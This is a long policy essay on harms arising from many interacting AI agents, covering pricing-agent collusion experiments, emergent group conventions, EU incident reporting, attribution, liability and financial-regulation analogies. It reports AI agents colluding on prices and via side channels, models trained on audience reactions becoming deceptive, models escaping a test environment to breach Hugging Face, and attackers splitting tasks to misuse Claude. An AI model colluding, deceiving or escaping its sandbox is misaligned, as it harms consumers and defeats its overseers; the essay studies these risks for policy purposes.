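These experiments involve a simple market with two sellers. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (Keppo, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests what happens when the sellers differ or when there are more than two. They used DeepSeek-R1, an openly available model, and set each agent's patience by telling it how far ahead to maximise profit.

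| Sellers | Price above the competitive level |
|---|---|
| Two short-sighted agents | about 0% |
| Two patient agents | 22% |
| One patient, one short-sighted | 10% |
| Two agents, one with less data on rivals' past prices | 7% |
| One patient agent, one Q-learning program | 2% to 8% |
| Three patient agents | 36% |
| Four patient agents | 11% |
| Five patient agents | 3% |
| Two patient agents, one built on a larger model | 21% |

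Most differences between sellers weakened collusion, but a difference in model size did not. The larger model set a high price and the smaller one followed. Three sellers reached higher prices than two, but took longer to do so.

Telling an agent to be less patient doesn't always lower prices. When Fish and colleagues told GPT-4 agents that earlier profit is always preferable to later profit, prices hardly changed, and the agents mentioned price wars 1.7 times as often in their notes.

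The way a company connects a model to its market also affects prices. In experiments by Bichler and colleagues, agents that set one price each period after reading the full history, including the rival's prices, kept prices high even when all customers bought from the cheapest seller. Agents that read a summary and issued a set of price probabilities every 25 periods moved towards competitive prices when they faced each other. In some mixed markets, one agent kept returning to a high price while the other charged slightly less, and both prices stayed above cost. An auditor who examined only the model and its instructions would miss these differences.

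A better standard for each agent would probably not solve the problem. A rule against answering a price cut with a price cut would ban ordinary competition. A rule against charging more than the competitive price would require each seller to know that price, which depends on its rivals' costs and customer behavior. A pricing agent may also pass a test against one opponent but keep prices high against another. These high prices therefore qualify as an ecosystem-level harm.

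### Why competition law needs an agreement

American law forbids contracts and conspiracies that restrain trade, and EU law forbids agreements and "concerted practices" between companies. Neither stops a shop from watching a rival's prices and choosing its own, even if both end up charging the same high price, and a court could hardly order a shop to ignore its rival's prices.

These rules can deal with some uses of pricing software. People who agree on a price and use a program to apply it have formed an ordinary cartel. When rivals give confidential data to one supplier and follow its pricing recommendations, a court may find a hub-and-spoke conspiracy, in which the supplier connects sellers who never speak to each other. But if each seller has its own agent and tells it only to maximise profit, there may be no agreement. Fish and colleagues describe merchants who act in good faith. A cautious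 merchant might even ask the model whether it would collude, and GPT-4's response to that question was that it would not.

Some economists therefore propose regulating pricing rules instead of communication. An authority can't read a person's reasons, but it could read a program's rules in its code and ban rules that punish price cuts. Clark and Ershov also suggest testing suspicious programs in simulated markets before companies use them. Simulation could work for language models, although the results would depend on the simulated rivals. Reading the code would not help much, because no line of a language model's code specifies how to respond to a price cut.

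Germany's Monopolies Commission, which advises the government, suggested in 2018 that if evidence of algorithmic collusion grew, companies might have to prove that their algorithms had not contributed to an infringement. This would make it easier to establish an algorithm's role, but someone would still have to show an infringement first.

### What had changed by 2026

Most of the legal changes concern software that several competitors share. The best-known case is against RealPage, whose software recommends rents to landlords. The US Justice Department accused the company of using landlords' confidential data to help them avoid competing. Under a settlement proposed in November 2025, RealPage may not use competitors' current private data to recommend a rent, and any private data it trains its models on must be at least a year old. The experiments by Keppo and colleagues give this approach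 some support, since limiting one agent's access to its rival's past prices cut the price rise from 22% to 7%.

Hotels on the Las Vegas Strip won a similar case. In *Gibson v. Cendyn* (August 2025), a federal appeals court held that competing hotels do not restrain trade merely because each buys a licence for the same pricing software. The guests who sued had not shown that the software passed confidential information between the hotels.

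Since January 2026, California's antitrust law has banned using or distributing a "common pricing algorithm" as part of an agreement to restrain trade, and coercing someone into adopting a price that the algorithm recommends. The term covers any method used by two or more people that draws on competitors' data to influence prices. Plaintiffs also no longer need to set out facts suggesting that the sellers did not act independently, so their cases are less likely to be dismissed at the first stage. New York went further for housing. Since December 2025, it has barred landlords from knowingly or recklessly setting rents on the advice of software that coordinates data from several landlords.

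PYMNTS's *California Consumers Sue Gas Stations Over AI Price Fixing* (2026) reports a proposed class action in the United States over petrol prices, against Walmart, Marathon, BP and others. According to Law360's *Marathon, BP Accused Of Using Algorithm To Fix Gas Prices*, the drivers allege that the retailers handed confidential data and pricing decisions to a software company, Kalibrate. If they can prove this, they will have shown the kind of shared supplier that the law can already address. The German study found higher margins but did not establish any such link.

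The California law would probably not apply to two shops that independently use the same general-purpose model to set prices from publicly available price data. The model might count as a common pricing algorithm, but the shops would have no agreement, and nobody would have coerced them. The EU's AI Act does not help either, because setting retail prices is not on its list of high-risk uses.

Prosecutors are nevertheless putting more pressure on individual companies. Fish and colleagues quote Daniel Glad of the US Justice Department, who told a conference in May 2026 that "'The model did it' is not compliance." A company that has to understand its pricing software may notice that prices are suspiciously high. But it may not want to lower them if it has broken no law and would lose money.

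### When good conduct costs money

The shops' profits can also describe two sellers whose agents write advertisements. Each seller earns 10 if both advertisements are honest and 6 if both exaggerate, because customers stop believing either of them. A seller that exaggerates alone earns 15. Honesty lasts between patient sellers under the same conditions as high prices did, including the patience threshold of 5/9.

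But customers gain when a seller is tempted into cutting prices and lose when it is tempted into exaggerating. Agents that are better at cooperating with rivals would therefore keep prices higher but exaggerate less. Cooperation also requires repeated encounters, because two agents that meet only once on the open internet have no later profits to lose, however patient their principals are.

*When AIs Become Unruly Swarms* (Bariach and Law, 2026) argues that a group of well-aligned agents could lose out to agents that follow other values or none. In its example, a hundred fishing boats hear a radio warning about whales. Ninety turn back, and ten carry on and return with a full catch. Bariach and Law ask how many will turn back next time. Reputation, law and shared norms restrain people, at least partly, but they argue that agents do not yet have an equivalent.

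The norm can disappear even if no captain changes their mind. Suppose one boat ignores warnings for every nine that turn back, and owners reinvest their earnings, so the number of boats that ignore warnings grows 20% faster each season than the rest. After 13 seasons those boats are the majority, since 1.2¹³ is about 10.7, which is more than nine. The same could happen to agents if customers keep choosing whichever product brings in more sales.

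*Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) tested the effects of competing for an audience on two small language models that wrote sales pitches, election messages and social media posts. Other language models played the audience and chose between competing texts, and the researchers trained the writing models on these reactions. In the headline results, training raised sales by 6.3% and deceptive marketing by 14.0%. In elections, it raised vote share by 4.9% and disinformation by 22.3%. On social media, it raised engagement by 7.5% and disinformation by 188.6%. The models became less truthful despite instructions to stick to the facts.

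These percentages are relative increases, so a large one can start from a low base. The audience was also simulated, whereas real customers can return a product or stop trusting a brand. The experiment still shows that training that rewards only sales can make an agent less honest, even when the seller asks it to be honest.

Deception of this kind is not clearly an ecosystem-level harm. A standard for individual agents could forbid misleading claims, and if every agent met it, the harm would be gone. The same is true of the boats. Competition makes such a standard harder to maintain. A company that holds its agent to a higher standard than the law requires will lose sales to less careful rivals, so conduct will tend to fall towards the legal minimum. A strict rule for each agent can prevent this if somebody enforces it against nearly everyone.

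### What groups do that their members do not

Groups of agents can also develop habits that nobody chose. In *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations*, Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025) had language-model agents play a naming game in groups of 24 to 200. In each round, two agents picked a name from a list, such as a letter of the alphabet. They gained points if they chose the same name and lost points if they didn't. Each agent remembered only its own last few rounds and did not know that it belonged to a group, yet whole groups settled on a single name.

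Some names won far more often than they would by chance, even when an agent with no history showed no preference between them. This can happen, for example, if an agent picks A or B equally often at first but, after a failed match, is slightly more likely to switch to A than to B. A test of a single fresh agent would find no bias, but over hundreds of rounds the small difference would grow into a strong group preference. A large enough minority that always used another name could also convert the whole group, and the size needed varied between models.

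A preference for one letter is harmless, but the same process could matter if agents developed a convention about which suppliers to trust. Fairness tests usually examine one system at a time, and in this case every system would pass.

Groups may also gain abilities. In *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models* (2025), Riedl gave groups of agents a hidden target number. The agents each guessed a number without communicating, and learned only whether the sum of their guesses was too high or too low. Agents that all react alike do badly at this task. Suppose the target is 295 and ten agents' guesses add up to 300. If each agent lowers its guess by 1, the total drops to 290, and if each then raises its guess by 1, the total returns to 300. To reach 295, some agents must change their guesses while others keep theirs.

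Riedl measured whether the overall state of a group of agents predicted what came next better than its separate members did. Agents without special instructions showed some of this joint structure but little useful coordination. Giving each agent a different personality produced stable differences between them. When Riedl also told the agents to think about what the others might do, they took on complementary roles aimed at the shared target. The group's ability to divide up the work therefore depended on instructions that a person had written for each member.

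Others make larger claims. In *AI Colonies Are Coming*, Giansiracusa (2026) argues that the frontier of AI is what many models can accomplish together. In *I study tribal psychology and build AI agents for my business students*, Morris (2026) suggests that rogue agents may be forming tribes. Reid and colleagues want organisations to prepare for failures that include collective abilities no single agent has and no principal approved. Neither the naming game nor the guessing game comes close to showing a dangerous ability of this kind.

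### From laboratory groups to open markets

Most laboratory experiments use copies of one model, which probably makes coordination easier than in a real market. Real sellers use a mixture of models, older programs and human judgement, and the results from Keppo and colleagues suggest that such mixtures often bring prices down. But many sellers may choose the same popular model, which would make a real market more like the experiments.

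Experimenters also keep the same agents together for hundreds of rounds. This resembles petrol stations on one road, which compete every day, but agents on the open internet may deal with thousands of strangers. Conventions and high prices should be harder to maintain among strangers.

Some laboratory restrictions probably make collusion look harder than it is. Fish and colleagues let their agents communicate only through prices. They cite a 2026 experiment by the company Andon Labs in which agents had other ways to communicate and used them to collude. *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (2024) found that agents selling several products can divide the market between them. An authority looking only for matching prices might overlook this.

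Most companies still don't let agents act without approval, which limits all these effects for now. Pricing is further along. Delta and Virgin Atlantic have adopted generative AI pricing tools, according to Fish and colleagues, and so has Xianyu, China's largest second-hand marketplace. Keppo and colleagues note that there is little public data on language-model pricing because it is so new. The German stations adopted their software in 2017, and the first peer-reviewed estimate of its effect on margins appeared in 2024.

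## Who answers for a harm with no single cause

A driver who overpaid for petrol in Germany could not have known it from the receipt. Even from the study of station margins, the driver could not have learned whose pricing software to blame, because the rise in margins depended on rival stations having the software too.

Before anyone can compensate a victim, somebody has to notice the harm, reconstruct how it happened and decide who is responsible. The rules for these steps mostly assume that one identifiable system went wrong. A provider reports on its own system, an investigator looks for the faulty component, and a court asks whether the harm would have happened without the defendant's conduct. If it would not have, the defendant pays.

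### Reporting serious incidents

Article 73 of the EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents to national authorities. Draft guidance from the European Commission (2025) repeats the Act's definition of a serious incident as any incident or malfunction that "directly or indirectly" leads to death, serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of fundamental-rights law, or serious harm to property or the environment.

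The provider normally has 15 days to report the incident after learning of it, but only 10 if someone has died and two if critical infrastructure is disrupted. It must also investigate, assess the risk and take corrective action. Before informing the authorities, it may not alter the system in ways that could affect later findings about the cause. If a deployer discovers the problem and the provider does not answer within 24 hours, the deployer takes on the duty to report, according to Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #30*.

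The duty has not started in practice. The Act originally set its start date as August 2026. In the Omnibus, the European Union postponed the rules that make a system high-risk, but the postponement does not name Article 73. The article may therefore formally apply already, even though no systems count as high-risk yet. *Draft guidelines for public consultation on artificial intelligence*, a page from Latvia's central bank, Latvijas Banka, gives the duty the same start dates as the other high-risk rules, the first in December 2027. The page also still lists the Commission's guidance as a draft, although the Act required it by August 2025.

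Article 55 of the EU AI Act already requires providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to report serious incidents to the AI Office. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* explains that the Commission has made clear that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, which should make companies more willing to report.

In July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped their test environment during a cybersecurity evaluation and broke into part of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch and Bastians, 2026) says that OpenAI disclosed this to the AI Office, but warns that future incidents may not be reportable. The Commission has since asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents occurred, where they affected the EU and what the companies changed afterwards (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter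 #115*). Reporting was relatively simple in the Hugging Face case because OpenAI knew the models were its own.

### What the reports would miss

Fernández Ashman, Anwar and Bieńkiewicz (2026) object in *EU Regulations Are Not Ready for Multi-Agent AI Incidents* that the draft guidance on Article 73 assumes one system, one event and one line of causation. Their objection is only partly right. According to Latham & Watkins' *European Commission Publishes Draft Guidance Reporting Serious AI Incidents*, an indirect causal link is enough under the guidance. That should cover, for example, a diagnostic tool that misreads a scan and leads a doctor to choose the wrong treatment.

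Better guidance would not help with some of the critics' own examples. German petrol pricing and the Flash Crash both involve uses outside the Act's high-risk list. In another example, a cyberattack that Anthropic reported in November 2025, the attackers split their work into innocent-looking tasks for Anthropic's model Claude. Claude is a general-purpose model, so Article 55 is the more relevant provision.

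A more serious problem is how little each provider can see. In *Operationalizing the EU AI Act for Multi-Agent AI Systems*, a policy brief for the Quebec AI institute Mila, Nugteren points out that each provider would report only what appears in its own logs. If a model's tendencies and a product's design both contributed to a harm, the model's provider would report to the AI Office and the product's provider to a national authority. National authorities must pass serious incidents on to the Commission, which includes the AI Office, so both reports should reach the same institution. But the Act doesn't specifically assign anyone to match them.

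Nugteren also describes draft guidelines from May 2026 that would treat linked components as a single system if they together influence a high-risk decision, so a company could not avoid the rules by splitting a recruitment tool into five small agents. The guidelines would not group together agents that different companies run for their own purposes.

The critics have a stronger case about outsiders. Fernández Ashman and colleagues note that the draft guidance gives users, researchers, civil society groups and whistleblowers no structured way to report an incident. Percy and d'Avila Garcez (2026) observe in *The AI Accountability Ecosystem in the Era of Large Language Models* that such people often identify failures. They may also be the only ones who can see a pattern across companies. For example, an applicant rejected by ten employers knows about all ten rejections, while each employer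 sees only its own. Article 85 of the Act lets anyone complain to an authority about a breach, but if the tools that rejected the applicant were all lawful, there is no breach to report.

### What attribution needs

Attribution, or establishing which agents and principals caused an outcome, is hard even in good conditions. Nugteren cites a 2025 experiment by Zhang and colleagues in which AI models tried to work out why teams of agents had failed at a task. The models named the right agent 53.5% of the time and the exact step 14.2% of the time. Human experts needed more than 30 hours to label the failures and marked 15% to 30% of cases as uncertain. Newer models probably do better, but they still depend on someone having kept logs. The experiment also assumed that a single agent was responsible for each failure.

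When a harm involves several companies, an investigator first needs to know whose agents took part. Each running copy of an agent can carry an identifier signed with a cryptographic key that a bank, platform or public registry has tied to a person or company. Other agents can check the signature before they do business with that copy.

The investigator also needs a record of who authorized each agent to do what. Suppose a clinic allows its purchasing agent to spend €5,000 on gloves. The agent asks a broker's agent to find a supplier, and the broker's agent orders €50,000 worth. If each grant of authority is a signed message that states its purpose and limit, the investigator can see that the broker's agent exceeded its authority and that the supplier's agent failed to check the limit. Without those messages, the supplier's agent would have had no limit to check the order against.

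It must also be possible to match the companies' logs with each other. The clinic may record the purchase as request 4417 and the supplier as order B-92, and their clocks may be two minutes apart. A person can match one such purchase by hand, but not millions. Passing a shared reference number along with each request would solve much of this problem.

The AI Act will require high-risk systems to record events automatically and deployers to keep the logs for at least six months, but it does not require one company's logs to match another's. Nannini and colleagues list a draft standard on AI system logging. After pilot projects, Nugteren wants European standards bodies to also cover agent identifiers and logging across providers. Reid and colleagues also name agent identity standards as a gap.

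Even good records can miss influence that isn't passed on in a message. In the valve maker's case, the banks' logs would show the low credit score but not the misread news report behind it.

### Moltbook and the price of identity

Moltbook, the social network for agents, shows that the number of agents is a poor guide to the number of people behind them. In early 2026, the security firm Wiz found that anyone could read and change the site's database, which listed about 17,000 human owners for more than 1.5 million agents, an average of 88 each. The site also had no reliable way to tell an AI agent from a person running a script.

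The database linked agents to their owners, which is necessary for attribution. It also exposed private messages, about 35,000 email addresses and the secret keys that agents used to post. Anyone with a key could post as someone else's agent, so a post under an agent's name proved little about who had written it.

Even a secure identity system creates a privacy risk. A person's agent might book a clinic appointment, compare divorce lawyers and donate to a political party. If it used the same identifier each time, anyone who collected the logs could build a detailed profile of its owner. A new identifier for every transaction would prevent this, but it could make one owner with 88 agents look like 88 owners.

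One possible compromise is to identify agents much as number plates identify cars. Other agents would see only a pseudonym, and the organisation that issued it would reveal the agent's owner when a court or regulator had good reason to ask. People would still have to trust the issuer to keep its list of owners safe and refuse improper requests.

American financial regulators faced the same problem after the Flash Crash. They ordered the creation of the Consolidated Audit Trail, a database meant to link orders for shares and options to the customers behind them. Critics objected to holding so much personal information in one place, and in 2025 the Securities and Exchange Commission dropped the requirement to report customers' names, addresses and birth years. Regulators can still follow a customer's trades through a coded identifier and ask the broker for the name. A similar system for AI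 agents could sensibly start with those that companies use to trade or set prices, because they raise fewer privacy concerns than personal assistants.

### Three firms and the "but for" test

Even with complete records, a court may be unable to determine who is responsible for a harm. Suppose three firms each run one agent, a harm occurs if at least two of the agents act, and all three do. Courts usually begin with the "but for" test, under which a defendant caused a harm only if it would not have occurred without the defendant's conduct. If the first firm's agent had not acted, the other two would still have caused the harm, so the first firm is not a cause under this test. The same reasoning applies to the second and third firms.

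If only two agents had acted, each would have been necessary, and both firms would have been responsible under the test. Because a third agent also acted, no single agent was necessary, so the test makes none of the three firms responsible. The same problem arises in the sell-off. It takes two hundred agents to keep the selling going, so when three hundred funds sell, no single fund's agent is necessary.

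This reasoning could also keep a harm out of incident reports. Under Article 73, a provider must report once it has established a causal link between its system and the incident, or the reasonable likelihood of one. A provider that asks whether the harm would have happened without its system may conclude in good faith that it would have.

Lawyers have long known about this problem. The American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, an influential summary of American law, describes almost the same case. Three people independently lean on a car parked at the edge of a mountain, and it rolls off. Any two of them would have been enough to move the car, and the *Restatement* treats all three as causes.

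The legal scholar Richard Wright developed a general version of this idea, the NESS test ("necessary element of a sufficient set"). An act is a cause if it belongs to a set of conditions that was enough to produce the harm and would not have been enough without it. Any two of the three agents form such a set, so all three firms count as causes.

Fault is often a bigger obstacle than causation. If several people carelessly lean on a parked car and together push it over a cliff, each of them is at fault. In an ecosystem-level harm, however, every firm may have taken reasonable care, and a negligence claim would then fail however the court defined causation. A court could decide that each firm should have foreseen what the others would do, but an investment fund that cannot see other funds' selling rules, for example, has a good defence.

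### Dividing the bill

Suppose a court holds the three firms responsible for a loss of €900,000. Under *joint and several liability*, the victim can collect the full amount from any one of them, and that firm can then claim €300,000 from each of the others. This protects the victim if one of the firms is bankrupt or untraceable, but the richest firm, or the easiest to find, may end up paying for everyone. In the sell-off, one fund out of three hundred could have to pay for the entire crash. The rule still gives firms a reason to avoid agents whose owners they can't identify.

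*Market-share liability* comes from lawsuits over DES, a drug that doctors prescribed to pregnant women for decades and that caused cancer in some of their daughters. Many daughters could not tell which company had made their mothers' pills. In *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980), California's Supreme Court allowed them to recover damages from manufacturers in proportion to each company's market share. If 1,000 victims each lose €10,000, a company that sold 30% of the pills pays €3 million. This is roughly fair, because its pills probably harmed about 300 of them.

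The calculation works because the pills were essentially identical and each victim's injury came from one manufacturer's product. AI agents differ from one another, so a careful provider with 30% of the market might cause 5% of the harm and still pay for 30%. In a sell-off, the damage also jumps at the tipping point instead of rising in proportion to the number of agents. The rule makes more sense when one untraceable agent among many caused each injury. It adds little in the three-firm case, where everybody knows who acted.

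*Strict liability* removes the need to prove fault. A company that uses explosives can be liable for the damage they cause, however careful it was, and a similar rule for agents could make firms liable even if they had met every standard. Victims would still have to prove causation, so courts would need something like the NESS test. Firms would also pay for outcomes they could not control, which might discourage harmless uses of agents. Insurance can spread such costs, but Fernández Ashman and colleagues report that Great American, AIG and W. R. Berkley want to exclude some AI-related liabilities from coverage.

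Strict liability could still prevent some harm. Suppose each of the three firms earns €100,000 by acting, and the firms that act split the €900,000 loss equally. If one firm is already acting, a second firm would trigger the harm by joining it and would owe €450,000, so it does better to stay out. Without liability, all three would act. But this assumes that each firm knows what the others are doing. A fund that could not see the other funds' agents would have to guess, and might give up a safe selling rule or keep a dangerous one.

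### The EU's product liability rules

EU countries have until 9 December 2026 to bring the revised Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) into national law. It covers products that companies place on the market after that date, and software, including AI systems, now counts as a product. The directive imposes strict liability, so a victim must prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused damage, but not that anyone was careless.

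Several provisions suit connected systems. When a court decides whether a product is defective, it must consider the foreseeable effects of other products used with it, including through interconnection. The court can order a company to disclose evidence. If technical complexity still makes a claim excessively difficult to prove, and the victim shows that a defect or causal link is likely, the court must presume that defect or link unless the company proves otherwise. Companies that are liable for the same damage are jointly and severally liable.

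Suppose an infusion pump and a hospital's ward software come from different makers, and a patient receives an overdose because each system misreads the other's signals. The patient could have a realistic claim against both makers.

The directive does much less for the financial harms in earlier examples. It lets individuals claim for death, injury, the loss of personal data files, and damage to property unless they use it only for work. It does not cover purely financial losses, such as the driver's expensive petrol or a pensioner's lost savings. The valve maker could not claim at all, because it is a company. An agent may also not count as defective if it is as safe as people are entitled to expect and nobody could have foreseen the harmful combination.

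The European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive in 2022 to make it easier to sue over carelessness. It would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems and, under certain conditions, presume that a defendant's fault led to an AI system's output. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement.

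The withdrawal matters less for ecosystem-level harm than for ordinary AI accidents, because victims would generally still have had to prove fault and show that the system's output caused the damage. Those are the hardest things to prove when many systems contributed and each met its standard.

Claims for purely financial loss therefore depend largely on national law. French courts compensate such losses much more readily than German courts do when they result from carelessness. After the same sell-off, a pensioner in Lyon might have a claim where one in Munich would not.

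## Whether other laws already fill the gap

Liability law mostly applies after the damage is done. Other laws, many of them older than any AI law, are meant to protect whole systems in advance. Central banks watch for selling that triggers more selling. Electricity grid operators must keep the network running when any single large power line or plant fails. Stock exchanges halt trading when prices fall too fast. A company that uses an AI agent to trade still has to obey market rules.

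On this view, ecosystem-level harm needs no framework of its own. AI agents interact in particular places, such as bond markets and power grids, whose regulators already employ the people who understand them. A new authority for AI ecosystems would have to learn about all these places from scratch, and would be writing rules for harms that researchers have so far seen mostly in simulations.

### Who prefers existing law

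Hacker and Holweg (2026), in *A pragmatic approach to regulating AI agents*, consider whether the AI Act needs a new category for "base agents", which many companies would build into their own products. One example is a coding agent that writes, tests and installs security updates on laptops around the world. A rule for the base agent would deal with its risks once, at the source. It would also close a gap, because such an agent is not on the Act's high-risk list and may run on a model too small to count as a systemic risk.

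They still find "no major urgency for regulatory reform". They argue that most of the risk comes from the underlying model, whose provider already has duties, and that another layer of rules would burden the small companies that build agents. Other EU laws cover much of the remaining risk: the Cyber Resilience Act, the NIS 2 Directive on the security of essential services, and product liability law. The Cyber Resilience Act's main security duties for digital products start in December 2027.

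This is a good argument against a new legal category for agents, but it does not settle much about ecosystem-level harm. The Cyber Resilience Act, like the AI Act, applies to one product at a time. Hacker and Holweg also discuss interaction mainly within one workflow, where a coordinating agent assigns tasks to others. Hacker also co-wrote the paper on systemic risk discussed earlier, which lists interactions between agents among the risks that the AI Act overlooks. The two papers are compatible if a new category for agents would not have covered those interactions either.

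Hacker and Holweg do want some changes, including a "traffic light" for contracts, which is a machine-readable statement of what an agent has authority to agree to. It would serve much the same purpose as the signed spending limits in the clinic example. It would be most useful if companies everywhere adopted the same format, which no single company can arrange.

Desai and Riedl (2026) would look to computer science before writing new rules modelled on human agents. They argue, according to The Regulatory Review's *Regulating Agentic Artificial Intelligence*, that the technical infrastructure around AI agents already constrains them, arguably more strongly than the law constrains human agents. For instance, an airline's server can refuse an agent's booking or limit its requests. Such controls could slow a rush of agents at one service, but each server's owner sees only the traffic to that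 server.

In *AI as Normal Technology*, Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan make resilience, the capacity of a society to withstand harm and recover from it, their main approach to catastrophic risk. They defend it further in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, also published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They oppose what they call extraordinary interventions, such as licences for releasing a model, because these restrict companies before any harm has occurred, burden people who did not cause it, and often bypass normal lawmaking. Such interventions also gain little time, since openly available models are only months behind the best ones. Computer worms once caused billions of dollars in damage, and the response was better patching and rewards for reporting flaws, not limits on who could own a computer. A RAND paper by Jackson (2026), *Winning the AI Pentathlon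 Requires Endurance*, also makes resilience a core part of national AI strategy.

Kapoor and Narayanan write about cyberattacks and biological weapons rather than interacting agents, but resilience would clearly help with cascades too. A hospital that can work on paper for a day is safer whether its computers fail because of a bad update, an attack or a bad interaction between agents. Resilience does much less about harms that involve no outage, such as petrol being a few cents too expensive for years or every employer repeatedly rejecting the same applicants.

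Their objection to extraordinary measures also has less force here, because collecting data from several hundred funds is routine work for a financial regulator. And they concede that governments have neglected resilience, partly because it needs many agencies to work together, which the American government does badly. That neglect weakens the argument that ordinary policy could be enough.

### Why sound banks did not add up to a sound system

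Finance is the best test of whether older law can deal with ecosystem-level harm, because its regulators have already changed their unit of analysis once. Before the 2008 crisis, they mostly checked banks one at a time. Their main concern was whether each bank had enough capital, the owners' money that absorbs losses before depositors and lenders lose anything.

Suppose a bank has assets of 100 and capital of 8, and a rule requires capital of at least 8% of assets. The bank loses 1 on bad loans, which leaves capital of 7 and assets of 99. To meet the rule again without raising new capital, it has to cut its assets to 87.5 (7 divided by 0.08), so it sells assets worth 11.5 and repays debt. When only one bank does this, it is prudent and has little effect on the market.

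Now suppose many banks hold similar assets and make the same loss. They all sell at once, and prices fall by 2%. Each bank loses another 1.75 on the assets it has kept, so its capital drops to 5.25 and it must cut its assets to about 66. This second round of sales, about 20 per bank, is larger than the first. Like the bond-selling agents, each bank has followed a rule meant to keep it safe.

Something like this happened with American mortgages. Banks around the world had bought securities backed by thousands of home loans, which spread each bank's risk but left many banks exposed to the same housing market. Similarly, any one lender could sensibly stop lending to a bank it had doubts about, but when all of them stopped, the bank ran out of cash. Northern Rock, a British mortgage bank, raised its dividend in July 2007 because regulators' new rules left it with spare capital. By September it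 could no longer borrow from the markets that funded it, and customers were queuing to withdraw their savings.

Some banks were also badly run or had hidden their risks, so stricter rules for individual banks would have helped. After the crisis, regulators tightened those rules and expanded *macroprudential regulation*, which aims at the stability of the whole financial system. One of its tools is a capital buffer that banks build up in good years and may use in bad ones, so that they don't all have to shrink at once.

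Another is the system-wide stress test. In an exercise completed in 2024, the Bank of England gave about 50 banks, insurers, pension funds and other firms the same imaginary market shock. Each firm reported what it would buy, sell or refuse to lend. The Bank worked out the combined effect, told the firms how conditions had changed, and asked again. It found that some funds were counting on loans that banks did not intend to make. A similar test could also find the tipping point of two hundred bond-selling agents, which no fund could find alone.

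### How regulators score the largest banks

Macroprudential regulation also requires more of a bank whose failure would hurt many others. The Basel Committee, an international group of banking supervisors, scores the largest banks in five equally weighted categories. For each measure, it divides the bank's figure by the total for a sample of large banks.

| Category | What the score counts | Share of the total, example bank |
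|---|---|---|
| Size | Loans, investments and commitments | 3.0% |
| Interconnectedness | Lending to and borrowing from other financial firms, and securities issued | 2.5% |
| Substitutability | Payments, assets held for clients, underwriting and trading | 4.0% |
| Complexity | Privately traded derivatives, assets that are hard to value, and securities held for trading or sale | 3.5% |
| Cross-border activity | Claims and debts abroad | 2.0% |

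The example bank's average is 3%, which the committee writes as 300 basis points. A bank with at least 130 points counts as globally systemic and must hold extra capital. The requirement is 1% of risk-weighted assets (total assets, with riskier ones counted more heavily) for banks with 130 to 229 points and 1.5% for those with 230 to 329, and it rises in steps to 3.5%. If the example bank has €800 billion of risk-weighted assets, it needs €12 billion more capital than it would if it were not globally systemic.

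About thirty banks are on the list at any time. They must also hold debt that authorities can convert into capital in a crisis, and prepare plans for winding down without a public bailout. Supervisors examine them more closely.

The score estimates how much damage a bank's failure would do, not how likely the bank is to fail. A careful bank can therefore face a high surcharge because of its position in the financial system. CrowdStrike faced no comparable requirement based on its position. The surcharge applies to each bank individually, but calculating it requires data on other banks.

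The score does not measure how similar banks are to each other. Two banks with 300 points each need the same extra capital whether they use the same AI model for every lending decision or have nothing in common. A small supplier of models to all thirty banks would not appear in the calculation.

### How well these tools have worked

Large banks entered the pandemic in much better shape than in 2008 and kept lending through it. The strain in March 2020 appeared elsewhere, as funds and companies rushed to sell bonds for cash. This continued until central banks bought bonds on a huge scale. American stock exchanges halted all trading on four days that month, which gave investors time to think, but prices kept falling for several days after the last halt.

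The clearest warning for AI comes from British pension funds. Many had borrowed against government bonds, and when bond prices fell sharply in September 2022, they had to sell bonds to meet demands for cash, which pushed prices down further. The Bank of England stopped the spiral by buying £19 billion of bonds. Its Financial Policy Committee had examined this risk in 2018, but the price moves of 2022 were much larger and faster than it had considered. Regulators have since made the funds involved hold larger reserves.

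So a supervisor with the right mandate can identify the right mechanism and still underestimate it. But the Bank also had the money and authority to intervene within days. Nobody has comparable means to stop a failure among other systems, such as hiring tools.

The list of systemic banks has a mixed record too. Credit Suisse was on it and reported more capital than the rules required, but in March 2023 the Swiss government had to arrange its takeover by UBS, with public guarantees. Silicon Valley Bank was not on it, but American authorities protected all its depositors that month because they feared its failure would spread. Some banks also cut back certain business at the end of the year, when the committee collects the figures for their scores, and expand it again in January. A scoring system for AI companies would invite similar manipulation.

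### What financial authorities say about AI agents

The Bank of England's senior officials do not claim that their existing rules are enough for agents. The most direct statement is in *Agents of change* (Breeden, 2026), a deputy governor's speech at a European Central Bank forum in June: "Our frameworks were not built to contemplate autonomous agents." Breeden added that a human in the loop for every action was unlikely to be realistic. If agents respond to the same triggers in similar ways, they could make a market fall worse. Regulators therefore have to consider both whether firms use models well and whether the system can "observe and contain" the resulting behaviour.

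Breeden said the Bank is running experiments with the Bundesbank and the innovation arm of the Bank for International Settlements, which serves central banks, to learn which features of an agent's design lead to herding. The simulations could also test whether markets need a switch that stops trading everywhere if faulty AI models cause a collapse. For cyberattacks, Breeden asked whether one bank should be able to take over another's basic services, as Ukrainian banks arranged to do in 2022. In payments, the open problems include how people give an agent permission to spend, who pays for its mistakes, and how to stop AI firms from building closed systems that cannot work with each other.

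The Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee judged in the spring that firms were not yet using advanced AI, such as agents, in ways that posed a systemic risk, according to The Star's *Bank of England says it is testing AI risks to financial system* (2026). But the Bank's *Record of the Financial Policy Committee meeting on 27 March 2026* adds that the risks were likely to increase, "potentially rapidly", and that the committee had asked for more work on agents in payments and markets.

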